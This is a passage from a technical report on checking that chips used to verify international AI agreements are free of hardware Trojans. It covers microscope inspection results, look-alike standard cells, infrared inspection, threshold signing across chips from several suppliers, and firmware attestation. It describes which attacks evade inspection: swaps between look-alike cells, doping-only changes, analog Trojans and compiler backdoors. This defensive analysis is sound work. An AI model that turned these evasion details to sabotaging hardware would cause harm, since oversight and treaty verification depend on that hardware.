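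5. Software lays the image over the layout, so that it knows which component should be at each position.
6. Software compares the two and flags differences, and a person looks at what it has flagged.

In the digital parts of a chip, inspectors usually compare standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, such as single logic gates, from a foundry's library. *EVHA* (2022), a University of Florida proposal for an automated inspection system, counts any added, deleted or changed cell as a mismatch.

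That definition is hard to apply to real images because dirt, uneven brightness and stitching errors mean that two pictures of the same type of cell never match exactly. One approach is to compare each cell with a reference picture of its type and flag it if the similarity falls below a threshold, which has to be tuned to the images. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, instead flag a cell only when a different type from the library fits the picture clearly better than the type named in the layout. A speck of dirt lowers the fit to every type by a similar amount, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm under this rule.

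A clean result shows that the chip matches the layout, but the auditor still has to check that the layout matches the RTL that people reviewed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the research organisation RAND, describes two ways to do this. In circuit extraction, software recognises the transistors and wires in the layout and reconstructs the netlist, which an auditor can compare with the RTL. Alternatively, the auditor can rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout. But that software may give a different result each time, and running it for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

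### The Bochum experiment

The best public test of this kind of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos, Steffen Becker and colleagues presented in 2023. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains how they did it. Moos had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the silicon and the design files for chips from four process generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. (Smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer features.)

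Nobody could plant a Trojan in a finished chip, so Moos made small changes to the design files instead. This works as a test because software that compares the chip with the files can detect a mismatch whichever one was changed. The other researchers then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

They found 37 of the 40 alterations, missing three on the 28-nanometre chip and none on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips. The software also flagged about 500 untouched cells out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000. At a minute each, a person could check those in about a working day.

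Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same images with a new method and published a breakdown for 24 of the alterations, in which Moos had replaced one standard cell with another. The remaining 16 probably included changes to filler cells, which fill the gaps between working cells.

| Process | Cells swapped | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found with the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method |
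|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The original method therefore missed half of the swapped cells on the newest chip, which also produced more than two thirds of the false alarms. But the samples are small, so even finding all 18 swapped cells on the three older chips is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of about 85%.

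The new method found all 24 swaps, but this is weaker evidence than the 2023 result because the answers were already public and three of the researchers had worked on the original study. The method did badly on the 65-nanometre chip, where it mistook bright spots in the images for parts of the circuit. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

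Most of the effort goes into preparing and photographing the chip. The Bochum team used elaborate chemical and mechanical methods to expose the lowest layers, then took several thousand images. On the 28-nanometre chip, a hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. Becker said that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve the results.

Dorschel and colleagues ran their analysis on a laptop. It took about 5 hours for the 90-nanometre chip and about 26 hours for the 28-nanometre one, including a few hours of human review for each. They describe the running time as comparable to the 2023 method's.

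### Cells that look alike

The 2023 results did not establish why the newest chip was harder to check. A better microscope would help if the images were too poor, but not if different cells in the newer library look the same.

To find out, Dorschel and colleagues looked at vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots when the microscope views a chip from the back. They took 50 pictures of each type of cell, lined them up and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. This removed nearly all the random noise and left a clean pattern for each type. They then scored every pair of types that had the same width but different functions:

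similarity = vias that line up / all vias in both cells

In one example, the two cells have a total of 16 vias, and 12 of them line up, so the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28-nanometre one. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with a score of 1, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. If an attacker swapped cells within a pair that scores 1, the inspector would still see the pattern expected from the layout.

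Better equipment would solve only part of the problem, because sharper images can't separate identical patterns. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front would not help much, because the contacts in the worst pairs are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues limit their claim to the kind of images they had. They expect the problem to get worse in newer processes, but they studied only one library per generation, so the 28-nanometre library may just be worse than is typical for its generation.

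An older manufacturing process isn't necessarily safe, so an auditor should ask for tests of the particular cell library rather than rely on the process generation. In simulations of swaps within the ten most similar pairs of cells in each library, the detection method missed almost none at 90 nanometres, except in the one identical pair. At 65 nanometres, it missed about half of the swaps in two of the ten pairs and up to about a fifth in the others.

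Designers can easily avoid this problem by leaving look-alike cells out of the design. At 28 nanometres this means giving up nine types of cell, and designers can nearly always build the same logic from others. An attacker could still use the excluded types, because the foundry keeps them in its library, but would have to substitute them for cells that look different. Finding the look-alikes takes only one analysis per library. Foundries could also eliminate the problem by giving each type of cell a different pattern of vias.

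All these results assume an attacker who swaps cells from the foundry's own library. A single employee or a hacker with access to the files could do that without disturbing normal production. Dorschel and colleagues exclude a foundry that cheats as an organisation and can change anything, writing that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an unrestricted attacker. Their work therefore helps a regulator who trusts the manufacturer but worries about a rogue employee, and helps much less when the owner and the manufacturer belong to the same state. Pictures from the back also show only the lowest layers, so an auditor who suspects changes to the wiring higher up needs the slower layer-by-layer inspection.

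### An older process or a leading-edge die

These findings favour an older process for a guarantee processor on its own chip. Inspectors found every alteration at 40 nanometres and above, and the analysis took hours. The designers could also exclude look-alike cells from the start and, at 90 nanometres, use an open process design kit. However, the processor would be slower. It might sign statements and count operations well enough, but it would struggle to encrypt an accelerator's network traffic.

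A leading-edge accelerator is much harder to check this way. Imaging details half as wide takes four times as many pixels for the same area, and the die is large. If one cell in 3,000 still caused a false alarm, a die with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. The auditor also needs the layout for the comparison, and it is among the designer's most valuable secrets.

If the guarantee processor is a block on the accelerator's die, an inspector can avoid most of this work by scanning only that block, as Baker and colleagues suggest for security modules in general. They add that the inspector must then confirm that the block works as part of the chip and is not a decoy. To do this, the inspector has to trace the block's connections into the surrounding circuit, the part the designer least wants to show.

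This trade-off is difficult because an on-die block also has advantages. Petrie and Aarne point out that attackers find it much harder to interfere with signals that never leave the chip. It is also harder to divert accelerators from the factory before they have a guarantee processor, because the same mask prints both.

### Faster delayering

Speed matters because a treaty partner who learns about a Trojan two years after deployment has learned too late. The newest chips can have up to 100 layers, and working through them one at a time is slow. Baker and colleagues propose doing three things in parallel, at considerable expense:

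- Inspectors take many copies of the chip, grind each one down to a different layer and scan them all at once.
- They scan several copies of the same layer at the same time, since they need more than one to remove noise from the images.
- They divide each layer among many electron beams, or perhaps slice the chip and scan the pieces separately.

Checking each layer of a 100-layer chip on three separate copies would destroy 300 chips. That is affordable for a small guarantee processor but much less so for accelerators.

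Scanning different layers of different copies also has a weakness if the factory altered only some of the chips. If a change is visible in only one layer, inspectors can detect it only when an altered chip is among the three they ground down to that layer. Destroying 300 chips this way therefore gives no more protection than inspecting three chips completely. The number of chips an auditor should sample depends on how many the attacker needs to alter, which is a separate calculation.

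Baker and colleagues cite machines with 260,000 beams each as evidence that many beams are possible, but those machines write patterns onto masks, and nobody has shown that a microscope could read a chip the same way. Baker and colleagues class delayering, scanning and circuit verification as technically ambitious when the assurance has to be strong and timely. They also list matching a scanned layout to its source code as an open research problem, and report that most of their open problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

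An auditor who distrusts the designer's stated performance figures can also use a detailed scan to find how many operations an accelerator can perform per clock cycle. Auditors need that number to judge whether a developer has accounted for all of its computing.

### Changes that ordinary images can miss

The checks so far work only if a change alters a visible shape. Transistors also depend on doping, the small amounts of other elements that the foundry adds to silicon to control how it conducts. Researchers showed in 2013 that changing only the doping can sabotage a circuit. All the shapes stay the same, so the chip looks right in an ordinary electron-microscope image.

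Huang wrote in 2023 that such changes would be invisible to most forms of inspection, including electron microscopes and advanced X-ray methods. Dorschel and colleagues are less pessimistic. They cite work from 2014 in which researchers adjusted an electron microscope so that differently doped areas showed up with different brightness, and they think this could even distinguish some of the look-alike cells. They did not try it, and they expect that getting uniformly good images across a whole die would be expensive and difficult. An auditor could perhaps use it on only the few circuits that matter most, such as the random number generator and the part that handles the signing key, but the rest of the chip would remain open to the same attack.

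Huang suggests making the attack harder instead. The published examples targeted circuits with no defences against Trojans. If designers added such defences, an attacker would need to change more of the circuit, and a larger change is easier to find.

The tools that verify digital logic represent signals as ones and zeros. A small malicious analog circuit works with continuous voltages, so it can affect the chip without appearing in the digital model. Mavroudis and colleagues report that an analog Trojan evaded the defences known in 2017, including split manufacturing, in which two foundries each make some of the layers so that neither sees the whole design.

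Unlike a change in doping, an analog Trojan adds or alters shapes on the chip, and Baker and colleagues read earlier research as suggesting that inspectors could find even these Trojans by delayering selected areas. The added circuit may be tiny and sit among millions of legitimate cells, so inspectors have to compare both the cells and the gaps between them with the layout. If the attacker added the circuit before the layout reached the foundry, the chip will match the layout, and the auditor has to find the circuit by checking that everything in the layout corresponds to something in the netlist. This check is especially hard around the sensors, clocks and random number generators, which are legitimately analog and often have closed designs.

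### Looking inside without destroying the chip

An auditor who destroys a chip to inspect it learns only about that chip, and has to assume that the surviving ones are the same. Methods that leave the chip intact would avoid this assumption, but each is either less detailed or less convenient.

| Method | Finest detail | What it reaches | Speed and access | Chip survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Individual transistors | Each layer, once exposed | Thousands of images plus laboratory preparation | No |
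| Ordinary X-ray | Outline of the die, connecting wires | The whole package | Common equipment | Yes |
| X-ray ptychography | Pattern of transistors | The chip's structure in three dimensions | A few building-sized facilities worldwide | In principle |
| Infrared through the back | About 1 micron | The lowest metal layer | Exposures of a few seconds with a modified camera | Yes |

X-ray ptychography uses a computer to reconstruct an image of a chip from the way the chip scatters a high-energy X-ray beam. It is the only one of these methods that could show the transistors of an intact chip. However, it needs a particle accelerator such as the Swiss Light Source, so auditors couldn't use it on every device in a data centre. Huang also worries that someone could swap a device on its way to inspection or back without the owner or auditor knowing.

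Andrew Huang's Infra-Red, In-Situ inspection (IRIS) examines a chip where it is installed. Infrared light passes through the back of the chip, reflects off the lowest layer of metal and returns to a camera. This works because silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors respond faintly in that range if their infrared-blocking filter is removed. At 1,000 nanometres, the sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and 0.3 millimetres of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. The signal is therefore around a hundred times weaker than in a normal photograph, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds can compensate for this.

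Resolution limits what an inspector can see. Huang's sharpest published image had pixels 1.13 microns wide, about as fine as that light allows, while a logic gate in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 microns tall. An inspector can count a chip's memories, converters and other large blocks, and can measure a memory to within a few rows or columns even in a very new process, but cannot see individual gates or the swapped cells from the Bochum experiment.

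Huang proposes combining the infrared image with a self-test. The self-test exercises the small-scale logic that the camera can't resolve, but a Trojan might include extra circuitry that fakes the right answers. To counter this, the designer can have the test mix much of the chip's internal state into a checksum, so that a fake needs additional memory for each bit of state. With enough state, the faking circuit becomes large enough to show up in infrared. Huang estimates that a few bits would be enough at 28 nanometres, because the extra logic would disturb several square microns. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and adds that designers may need other measures to stop an attacker from spreading the extra logic thinly across the chip.

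The argument works only against Trojans that have to falsify the self-test results. A Trojan that stays idle during the test doesn't have to falsify them, and a swapped cell takes up no extra area. To detect either, the auditor still depends on electron microscopes.

IRIS also works only on some chips. The package must leave the back of the silicon bare. Huang explains in slides for a Chaos Computer Club congress that the manufacturer has to design for inspection. The silicon must also be lightly doped, as TSMC's is. Heavily doped silicon scatters too much light, and Huang suspects that Intel and the Chinese foundry SMIC use it. If he is right about SMIC, IRIS would not work on many Chinese-made guarantee processors, which are among those a foreign auditor would most want to check.

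The early results were also hard to repeat. In *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, Huang admits that he picked each sharp image in the first paper from dozens of blurred ones, and that the technique was then an unreliable way to check a full chip. He has since refined it.

He has also designed a chip for it, the Baochip-1x. CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) lists a small development board with the chip at $9.50, with deliveries due to start by the end of June 2026. Halfacree's *Andrew "bunnie" Huang Opens Crowdfunding for the Radically Open Dabao Baochip-1x Dev Board* describes the chip's design as "mostly open RTL", so it has closed parts, like the other open chips. *Verifiable Silicon Debuts at Scale*, in the magazine Open Source For You, reports plans to use the chip in badges for the hacker conference DEF CON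 34 and claims that users can verify that it matches its published design.

That claim is too strong. When a reader on Hacker News (2026) asked how to know that a Baochip-1x is what it is supposed to be, Huang replied that IRIS "does not give perfect verification" but was the best he could offer for now. He also said that bringing a chip to production in this process typically costs tens of millions of dollars, including several million for the masks. The board's low price is therefore a poor guide to what a purpose-built guarantee processor would cost to develop.

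Huang developed IRIS for people who want to check their own devices without trusting anyone else, but a visiting inspector could use the same camera. Before destroying a sample of guarantee processors, the auditor's laboratory could photograph each one in infrared. Inspectors could then compare every installed device with those pictures, if the enclosure has a window that lets infrared through or someone opens it for the visit. This would expose a substitute chip with a different arrangement of blocks or an unannounced revision, but not a second production run in which somebody had swapped a few cells.

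## Building a trustworthy processor from untrusted manufacturers

An inspector who takes apart fifty guarantee processors and finds nothing wrong may have missed a subtle change or sampled only clean chips. Designers can limit the harm from such a miss by building the device so that one bad chip can't produce a false statement by itself. Mavroudis and colleagues call this backdoor tolerance, meaning that the system stays secure even when some of its parts contain undetected Trojans. Backdoor tolerance also covers accidental manufacturing errors, since a faulty random number generator does the same damage whether or not anyone intended the fault.

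Every method of this kind replaces trust in a manufacturer with another assumption, usually that two companies or two governments won't work together.

### Configuring the circuit after manufacture

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the customer chooses after manufacture. The foundry makes a grid of nearly identical blocks with switchable wires between them, and a configuration file called a bitstream sets what each block computes. A block with four inputs typically stores 16 bits, one output for each combination of inputs, so it can perform any of 65,536 logic functions.

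Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee logic on FPGAs. Anyone can audit a published configuration, and an FPGA's uniform structure may make physical irregularities easier to find. An inspector could compare each block with its neighbours, and so rely less on the foundry's confidential layout. But this comparison would not detect a change that the foundry made identically to every block.

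The same logic can also be arranged on the grid in many ways, which makes it hard for a foundry to place a Trojan where it will affect a particular circuit. Suppose an FPGA has 10,000 blocks, the signing circuit uses 100 of them, and the auditor's software chooses their positions at random for each device. If the foundry hid a Trojan in one block, the signing circuit would have a 1% chance of using that block, so the Trojan would be useful in only about ten devices out of a thousand. *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (2017) extends the idea to running devices, which switch between at least two versions of the same circuit.

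But some parts of an FPGA are not uniform. According to *TPAD* (2015), manufacturers embed a growing number of fixed blocks, such as signal processors. The circuit that loads the bitstream is also fixed, and a Trojan there could read every arrangement. *TPAD* adds that FPGAs have high overheads compared with ordinary chips. It proposes a compromise with lower overhead, in which most of the chip is fixed and only the circuitry that checks for Trojans is programmable.

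An owner may also be able to reconfigure the FPGA. *Insights into the Mind of a Trojan Designer* (Ender, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker can plant a Trojan after shipment by altering the bitstream, without opening the chip. The device therefore has to check its bitstream as strictly as its firmware, and the enclosure has to keep out optical probes. Using an FPGA makes the auditor less dependent on the foundry but more dependent on whoever controls the configuration.

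### Three processors that vote

Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the results inside the device. If two processors disagree, the device can detect that something is wrong but can't determine which result is correct. With three, it can use the result that at least two agree on. Aircraft designers already use this method, and Mavroudis and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, whose flight computer repeats each computation on three processors and uses the majority result.

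Suppose each processor has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, independently of the others, and any two compromised processors can outvote the third. The vote then fails with probability

3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

A single processor would fail with probability 0.1, so voting cuts the risk by almost three quarters. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure. The calculation slightly overstates the risk, because Trojans from two unrelated attackers might report different false numbers and leave the device without a majority. Baker and colleagues therefore describe comparing devices from different suppliers as a way to detect "uncoordinated" backdoors.

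Voting protects the system's output, but according to *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020), a Trojan can still leak information from a system that votes. If all three processors hold a copy of the signing key, a Trojan in any one of them could leak the key by radio while that processor votes correctly for years. The owner could then forge statements without going through the vote. The circuit that counts the votes is another weak point because someone has to manufacture it too.

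Three processors are expensive if they have to keep up with an accelerator's network traffic, since each must handle all of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that designing even one fast processor that both sides trust may be difficult and has little precedent.

### A key that no single chip holds

Threshold signing deals with both the copied key and the vote counter. Each of n chips holds a share of the signing key, and at least k of them must take part to produce a signature. The auditor checks the result against one public key, as with an ordinary signature. If every chip checks a statement before contributing to the signature, a valid signature shows that at least k chips agreed, and no separate circuit has to count votes.

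Mavroudis and colleagues built a prototype called Myst that works this way. Its circuit board carries 120 smart cards in 40 groups of three, with the cards in each group coming from different manufacturers. An FPGA passes messages between the cards and a host computer. Mavroudis and colleagues assume that this FPGA may be malicious and may read, alter or drop any message.

To create a key, each card picks a secret random number and calculates a matching public value. The group's public key is the sum of the three public values. The corresponding private key is the sum of the three secrets, but no card ever adds them up. Before revealing its public value, each card must send the others a hash of it. Without this step, a malicious card could wait for the other two values and choose its own so that the total matched a private key it already knew.

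In a signing example with small numbers, the cards' secrets are 3, 5 and 9, and the private key is their sum, 17.

1. Each card picks a fresh random number: 20, 30 and 40, for a total of 90. The host receives only public values calculated from these numbers.
2. The host and the cards hash the combined public value together with the message to get a challenge, say 2.
3. Each card returns its random number minus its secret times the challenge. The results are 20 − 6 = 14, 30 − 10 = 20 and 40 − 18 = 22.
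4. The host adds them up and gets 56.

A single chip holding the whole key would have calculated 90 − 17 × 2, which is also 56. In practice, the numbers are 256 bits long, and the public values are points on an elliptic curve, from which nobody can feasibly work out the secrets.

A card must never use the same random number twice. If the first card reused its random number, 20, for a challenge of 5, it would return 5. The two answers would differ by 9 and the two challenges by 3, and dividing 9 by 3 gives the card's secret, 3. Myst numbers its signing rounds, and a card will not sign in a round it has already used.

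Signing took about 517 milliseconds, and the time did not grow as Mavroudis and colleagues increased the group from one card to ten, because the cards work in parallel. Decryption took 119 milliseconds, with an overhead below 1%. Only key generation slowed noticeably, by about 90 milliseconds for each extra card. With all 40 groups working, the board produced 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second. These figures exclude the 169 milliseconds per signature needed to prepare random numbers, a step the host arranged in advance. One group is easily fast enough to sign a statement at the end of a training run, but not to sign every message between accelerators.

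All three cards in the prototype must take part in signing, so two malicious cards can't recover the key or forge a signature, even with the help of the host and the FPGA. The key is safe even if all three cards are malicious, as long as they don't all cooperate. However, any one card can stop the group from signing. A two-of-three scheme would keep working if one card refused, but two colluding cards could then forge a signature. The spare groups don't help against sabotage, because each contains cards from the same three manufacturers. Mavroudis and colleagues chose the stricter setting because a card that refuses to work is easier to notice and replace than one that secretly leaks information.

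Myst also partly addresses the problem of closed random number generators. Each card encrypts a random contribution so that only the host can read it. The host then combines the contributions and hashes the result, which is unpredictable as long as at least one card's generator is honest.

Myst differs from a guarantee processor in several ways. Its cards check who is asking for a signature but not whether the statement is true, so an attacker who controls an authorised host can have them sign a false count. In a guarantee processor, each chip would have to do the counting itself, which is far beyond a smart card's capabilities. Myst also relies on a trusted operator to choose and set up the cards, and the owner of an AI data centre can't fill that role. The security proof for Myst's signatures covers only a small, fixed number of signatures and weakens exponentially as that number grows.

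Newer signature schemes have stronger proofs, though researchers are still improving them. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) strengthens FROST2, a version of the widely used FROST scheme, by two levels on a published scale with little loss of speed. Earlier researchers had assumed in their analyses of FROST2 that one party generates the key, which a guarantee processor should avoid. Dufka and Švenda (2023), in *Enabling Efficient Threshold Signature Computation via Java Card API*, brought threshold signing to standard smart cards. According to its documentation, *JCFROST*, a public implementation for such cards, is a demonstration and could be compromised by precise timing measurements. The owner of a guarantee processor could easily take such measurements.

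### Are the suppliers really independent?

Mavroudis and colleagues calculate the benefit of extra suppliers by assuming that suppliers are compromised independently. If each of k suppliers is compromised with probability p, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − p<sup>k</sup>, or 0.999 for three suppliers and p = 0.1. Under this assumption, adding suppliers looks like good value, because costs grow in proportion to k while the risk that all of them are compromised shrinks exponentially.

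Now add a 0.05 chance of a flaw common to all three processors. The vote succeeds only if there is no common flaw and at most one processor is compromised separately, so it fails with probability

1 − 0.95 × 0.972 ≈ 0.077

| Event | Separate flaws only | With a 0.05 chance of a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A lone processor is compromised | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| At least two of three are compromised (the vote fails) | 0.028 | 0.077 |
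| All three are compromised (a three-of-three key is lost) | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| At least one of three is compromised | 0.271 | 0.307 |

The common flaw nearly triples the risk that the vote fails and makes losing a three-of-three key about fifty times as likely. A majority vote among five processors would still fail with probability 0.058, and no number of suppliers could bring that probability below 0.05. An auditor would therefore gain more from reducing common flaws than from adding a fourth or fifth processor.

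Chips from rival companies could share flaws because the companies often use design software from the same few vendors. Their chips may also contain the same licensed processor core or memory block, or be made at the same foundry. Mavroudis and colleagues name five smart-card makers with their own foundries, including NXP, Samsung and Infineon, but far fewer factories make leading-edge chips. A fast guarantee processor would therefore have fewer independent sources than a smart card.

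Petrie and colleagues recommend developing one open-source block for the guarantee processor, possibly from OpenTitan or Caliptra. If three manufacturers build the same block, all three chips inherit any bug in it. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that with a single design house, Myst protects only against attacks during fabrication. Three separate designs would avoid this shared risk but would need three full reviews, and qualified reviewers are scarce. A single well-reviewed design made by three foundries is probably the better choice for a first device, as long as the auditor counts it as protection against foundries and not against designers. All of Myst's cards also run the same program, so an error in it would affect every group.

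An auditor can check for overlaps by listing, for each processor, who supplied the circuit design, the licensed blocks, the design software, the cell library, the masks, the wafers and the packaging, and who loaded the firmware. Anyone listed for two processors is a possible common cause of failure, and so is any government that could give secret orders to two of the suppliers.

The independence assumption fails if the owner's state makes one of the processors. The owner then controls one vote and needs only one more to win a two-of-three vote. If the other two processors each have a 0.1 chance of being compromised, the vote fails with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.19, which is higher than the 0.1 from relying on either one alone. If all three must sign, the probability is 0.01. Between rival states, the auditor should therefore insist that all three processors sign and that it supply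 at least one of them.

### More processors, more places to sabotage

Requiring unanimity lets the auditor's side harm the owner, because any one chip can block approval. This adds to the sabotage risk that Petrie and Aarne see in using several processors. In the example above, the chance that at least one processor is compromised rises from 0.1 with one processor to 0.271 with three, even if they share no common flaw.

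A two-of-three vote protects the owner only from a bad processor's vote. That processor might still leak the model passing through it, jam a shared connection or set off the enclosure's tamper response. Designers could limit these risks by giving each processor a one-way copy of the data and separate power, but the extra parts would also need inspection.

The effect of a veto depends on what the device does. If the device only verifies, a missing signature leaves a gap in the record that the parties can investigate. If it also enforces rules, a missing signature could idle thousands of accelerators during an international crisis. Owners therefore have good reason to reject unanimity for enforcement, even though auditors need it for verification. One solution would be to require all three processors to sign a statement but only two to keep the accelerators running.

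A lower threshold doesn't automatically keep the device working, either. *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures for Segmented Networks* (2023) explains that FROST sacrifices robustness for efficiency. If one participant misbehaves, the honest participants can identify it, but they have to abandon the signing attempt. The device would need a procedure for starting again without the one that misbehaved.

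### Watching the foundry, or hiding the design from it

The parties could instead concentrate on a single foundry. A state can buy from one it already trusts, and Baker and colleagues mention the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible example. A rival state is unlikely to accept chips from that source, however. For devices that both sides rely on, Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties oversee manufacturing and assembly themselves.

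Observers from each side might confirm that the mask maker received the agreed layout, check that the foundry used only those masks, and follow the wafers until the chips were packaged. This would make destructive imaging more informative, because the observers could pick the samples themselves and know they came from the same production run as the other chips. But observers can't see a change in doping by watching a machine, and the foundry's staff understand the process much better than any visitor. The foundry would also be reluctant to show its production methods to foreign officials. Baker and colleagues classify strong, timely oversight of manufacturing as technically ambitious. Observers also couldn't verify chips made before they arrived.

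Logic locking lets a foundry build a chip without knowing exactly what it does. Bellemare, who calls it logic encryption, explains that the designer locks the netlist and writes the unlocking key into the chip's memory after fabrication. In a simple version, the designer inserts extra gates, each of which passes a signal unchanged or reverses it depending on one bit of the key. With 64 gates, there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible keys, and the foundry can't tell which is correct from the layout alone, so it has trouble finding the right place for a Trojan. Attackers can target the key as it travels from the memory to the gates, a weakness Bellemare says researchers are trying to fix.

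Locking also offers little to parties who have published their design, though it may suit a company that wants to protect a secret one. A foundry with the published RTL knows how the unlocked chip should behave, so it can search for a key that makes the locked netlist behave that way. The parties would also have to agree on who holds the unlocking key.

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring and another adds the upper wiring, so the first sees the gates but not all of the connections between them. This protection depends on the two foundries not sharing information. A published netlist would help the first foundry guess the missing connections, although designers can arrange the chip so that several gates could fill each role. If ten gates look equally likely to be the attacker's target, an attacker who alters one at random has a 10% chance of choosing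 the right one. Mavroudis and colleagues report that defences of this kind become expensive at higher levels of security.

A more radical option is to do without a processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway for a cluster's network traffic that sanitises each packet and computes a hash of it. Passive optical splitters copy the light signals so that the parties can observe components they don't trust. A separate component, the warden, changes the timing of the hashes so that nobody can hide a message to the auditor in the delays between them. Part of the justification for this approach is a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The gateway avoids that problem by observing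 traffic from outside the accelerators, but this means it misses work that never leaves them.

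## Proving which firmware and keys a device uses

A guarantee processor can match its published design exactly and still run firmware that nobody has reviewed. That firmware could skip half of the operations it is supposed to count, and inspecting the circuits under a microscope wouldn't reveal it. Firmware can also change after delivery, so inspecting a sample at the factory doesn't show what the installed devices run. An auditor who can't visit every device has to use remote attestation, in which each device reports what firmware it is running.

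### One remote audit, step by step

1. The auditor reads the firmware's source code, or relies on reviewers who have read it.
2. The auditor compiles the source into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the device runs.
3. The auditor hashes the binary. The result is the reference measurement.
4. The auditor sends the device a fresh random number.
5. The device hashes its own firmware, signs the hash together with the random number and sends back the result.
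6. The auditor compares the two hashes, confirms that the random number is the right one and checks the signature against a list of genuine devices' public keys.

| Step | What it establishes | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source | The program follows the rules, as far as readers can tell | The readers missed nothing important |
| Compile it | This source and this compiler produce this binary | The compiler added nothing |
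| Hash the binary | A short value identifies the binary | Nobody can make a different file with the same hash |
| Send a random number | The reply is new and not a recording | The owner couldn't predict the number |
| Receive the signed reply | Somebody with the key signed this measurement | The device measured itself honestly, and nobody else has the key |
| Check the list | The key belongs to a listed device | The list is correct and up to date |

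The assumptions about the hash and the random number are safe with standard cryptography. The others depend on people, factories and hardware.

Devices usually load their firmware in stages, so the measurement has to cover all of them. If H is the hash function and "+" means joining two pieces of data, a device with three stages calculates:

- m₁ = H(start-up code)
- m₂ = H(m₁ + main firmware)
- m₃ = H(m₂ + rules)

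It signs m₃. A change to any stage changes m₃, and code that loads later can't remove an earlier stage from the calculation.

The same exchange already runs in commercial products. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that keeps an AI model encrypted until a customer's server proves it meets agreed conditions. The server's reply ties together the random number, a measurement of the running software and a temporary encryption key. A separate service checks that the signatures and the certificates behind them are valid, that no certificates have been revoked and that the reply is fresh. It then releases the decryption key in a form only the measured software can open.

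A guarantee processor needs a similar link between its attestation and its later statements. Otherwise, an owner could run the approved firmware during the check and then use different firmware to sign the operation count. To prevent this, the device can create a temporary signing key at start-up, include the public half in its attestation, and erase the private half whenever it restarts. The auditor then accepts a count only if that key signed it.

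The auditor also wants to know that the approved firmware was running between checks. Baker and colleagues list several ways to establish this. A hardware counter could increase on every clock cycle that the device runs without properly signed firmware, leaving a permanent record. The auditor could send queries at random times and demand quick answers, though this may not work for data centres that stay disconnected from outside networks for security. Electricity meters could show that the device never switched off. Manufacturers could also make secure boot impossible to disable, but attempts so far have left exploitable flaws.

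### Getting the same binary twice

The comparison in step 6 works only if the auditor's binary is bit-for-bit identical to the device's. Ordinary compilation often produces binaries that differ, because compilers may record the build time or a folder name, and may process files in a different order on another computer. An auditor who gets a different hash then can't tell whether a harmless timestamp or a backdoor caused the difference.

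A reproducible build removes these differences. The developers fix the compiler version and settings, strip out dates and folder names, and put the files in a fixed order, so that anyone with the same source gets the same binary. They also have to keep signatures and device-specific secrets in separate files, because an outsider can't recreate them. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says that two independent builds of its software kit matched across all 5,948 files. That is a good sign, but the claim comes from the company. For a guarantee processor, rival parties should each run the build on their own computers and publish the hash.

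Some of what a device measures may be private, such as the owner's code. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor and the owner could then produce the reference measurement together. They would simulate a compliant start-up inside a system that neither can spy on and that outputs only the final hash. This also helps when the auditor doesn't trust the hardware designer's published measurements, but both parties have to trust the system that runs the simulation.

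### When the compiler adds the backdoor

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in a lecture published in 1984 why reading source code isn't enough. He described a compiler that secretly inserts code into two programs. It adds a backdoor to the program that checks passwords, and it adds the code that makes both insertions to any new copy of the compiler. The attacker can then delete every trace from the compiler's source, because the compiler's binary still inserts the malicious code into each new version.

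A compiler like this could recognise the guarantee processor's firmware and weaken the operation counter. Reproducible builds would not reveal the change if all the parties used the same infected compiler, because they would all get the same infected binary and their hashes would match.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published diverse double-compiling, a method for checking a suspect compiler (A). It needs a second compiler (T), preferably one with a separate history.

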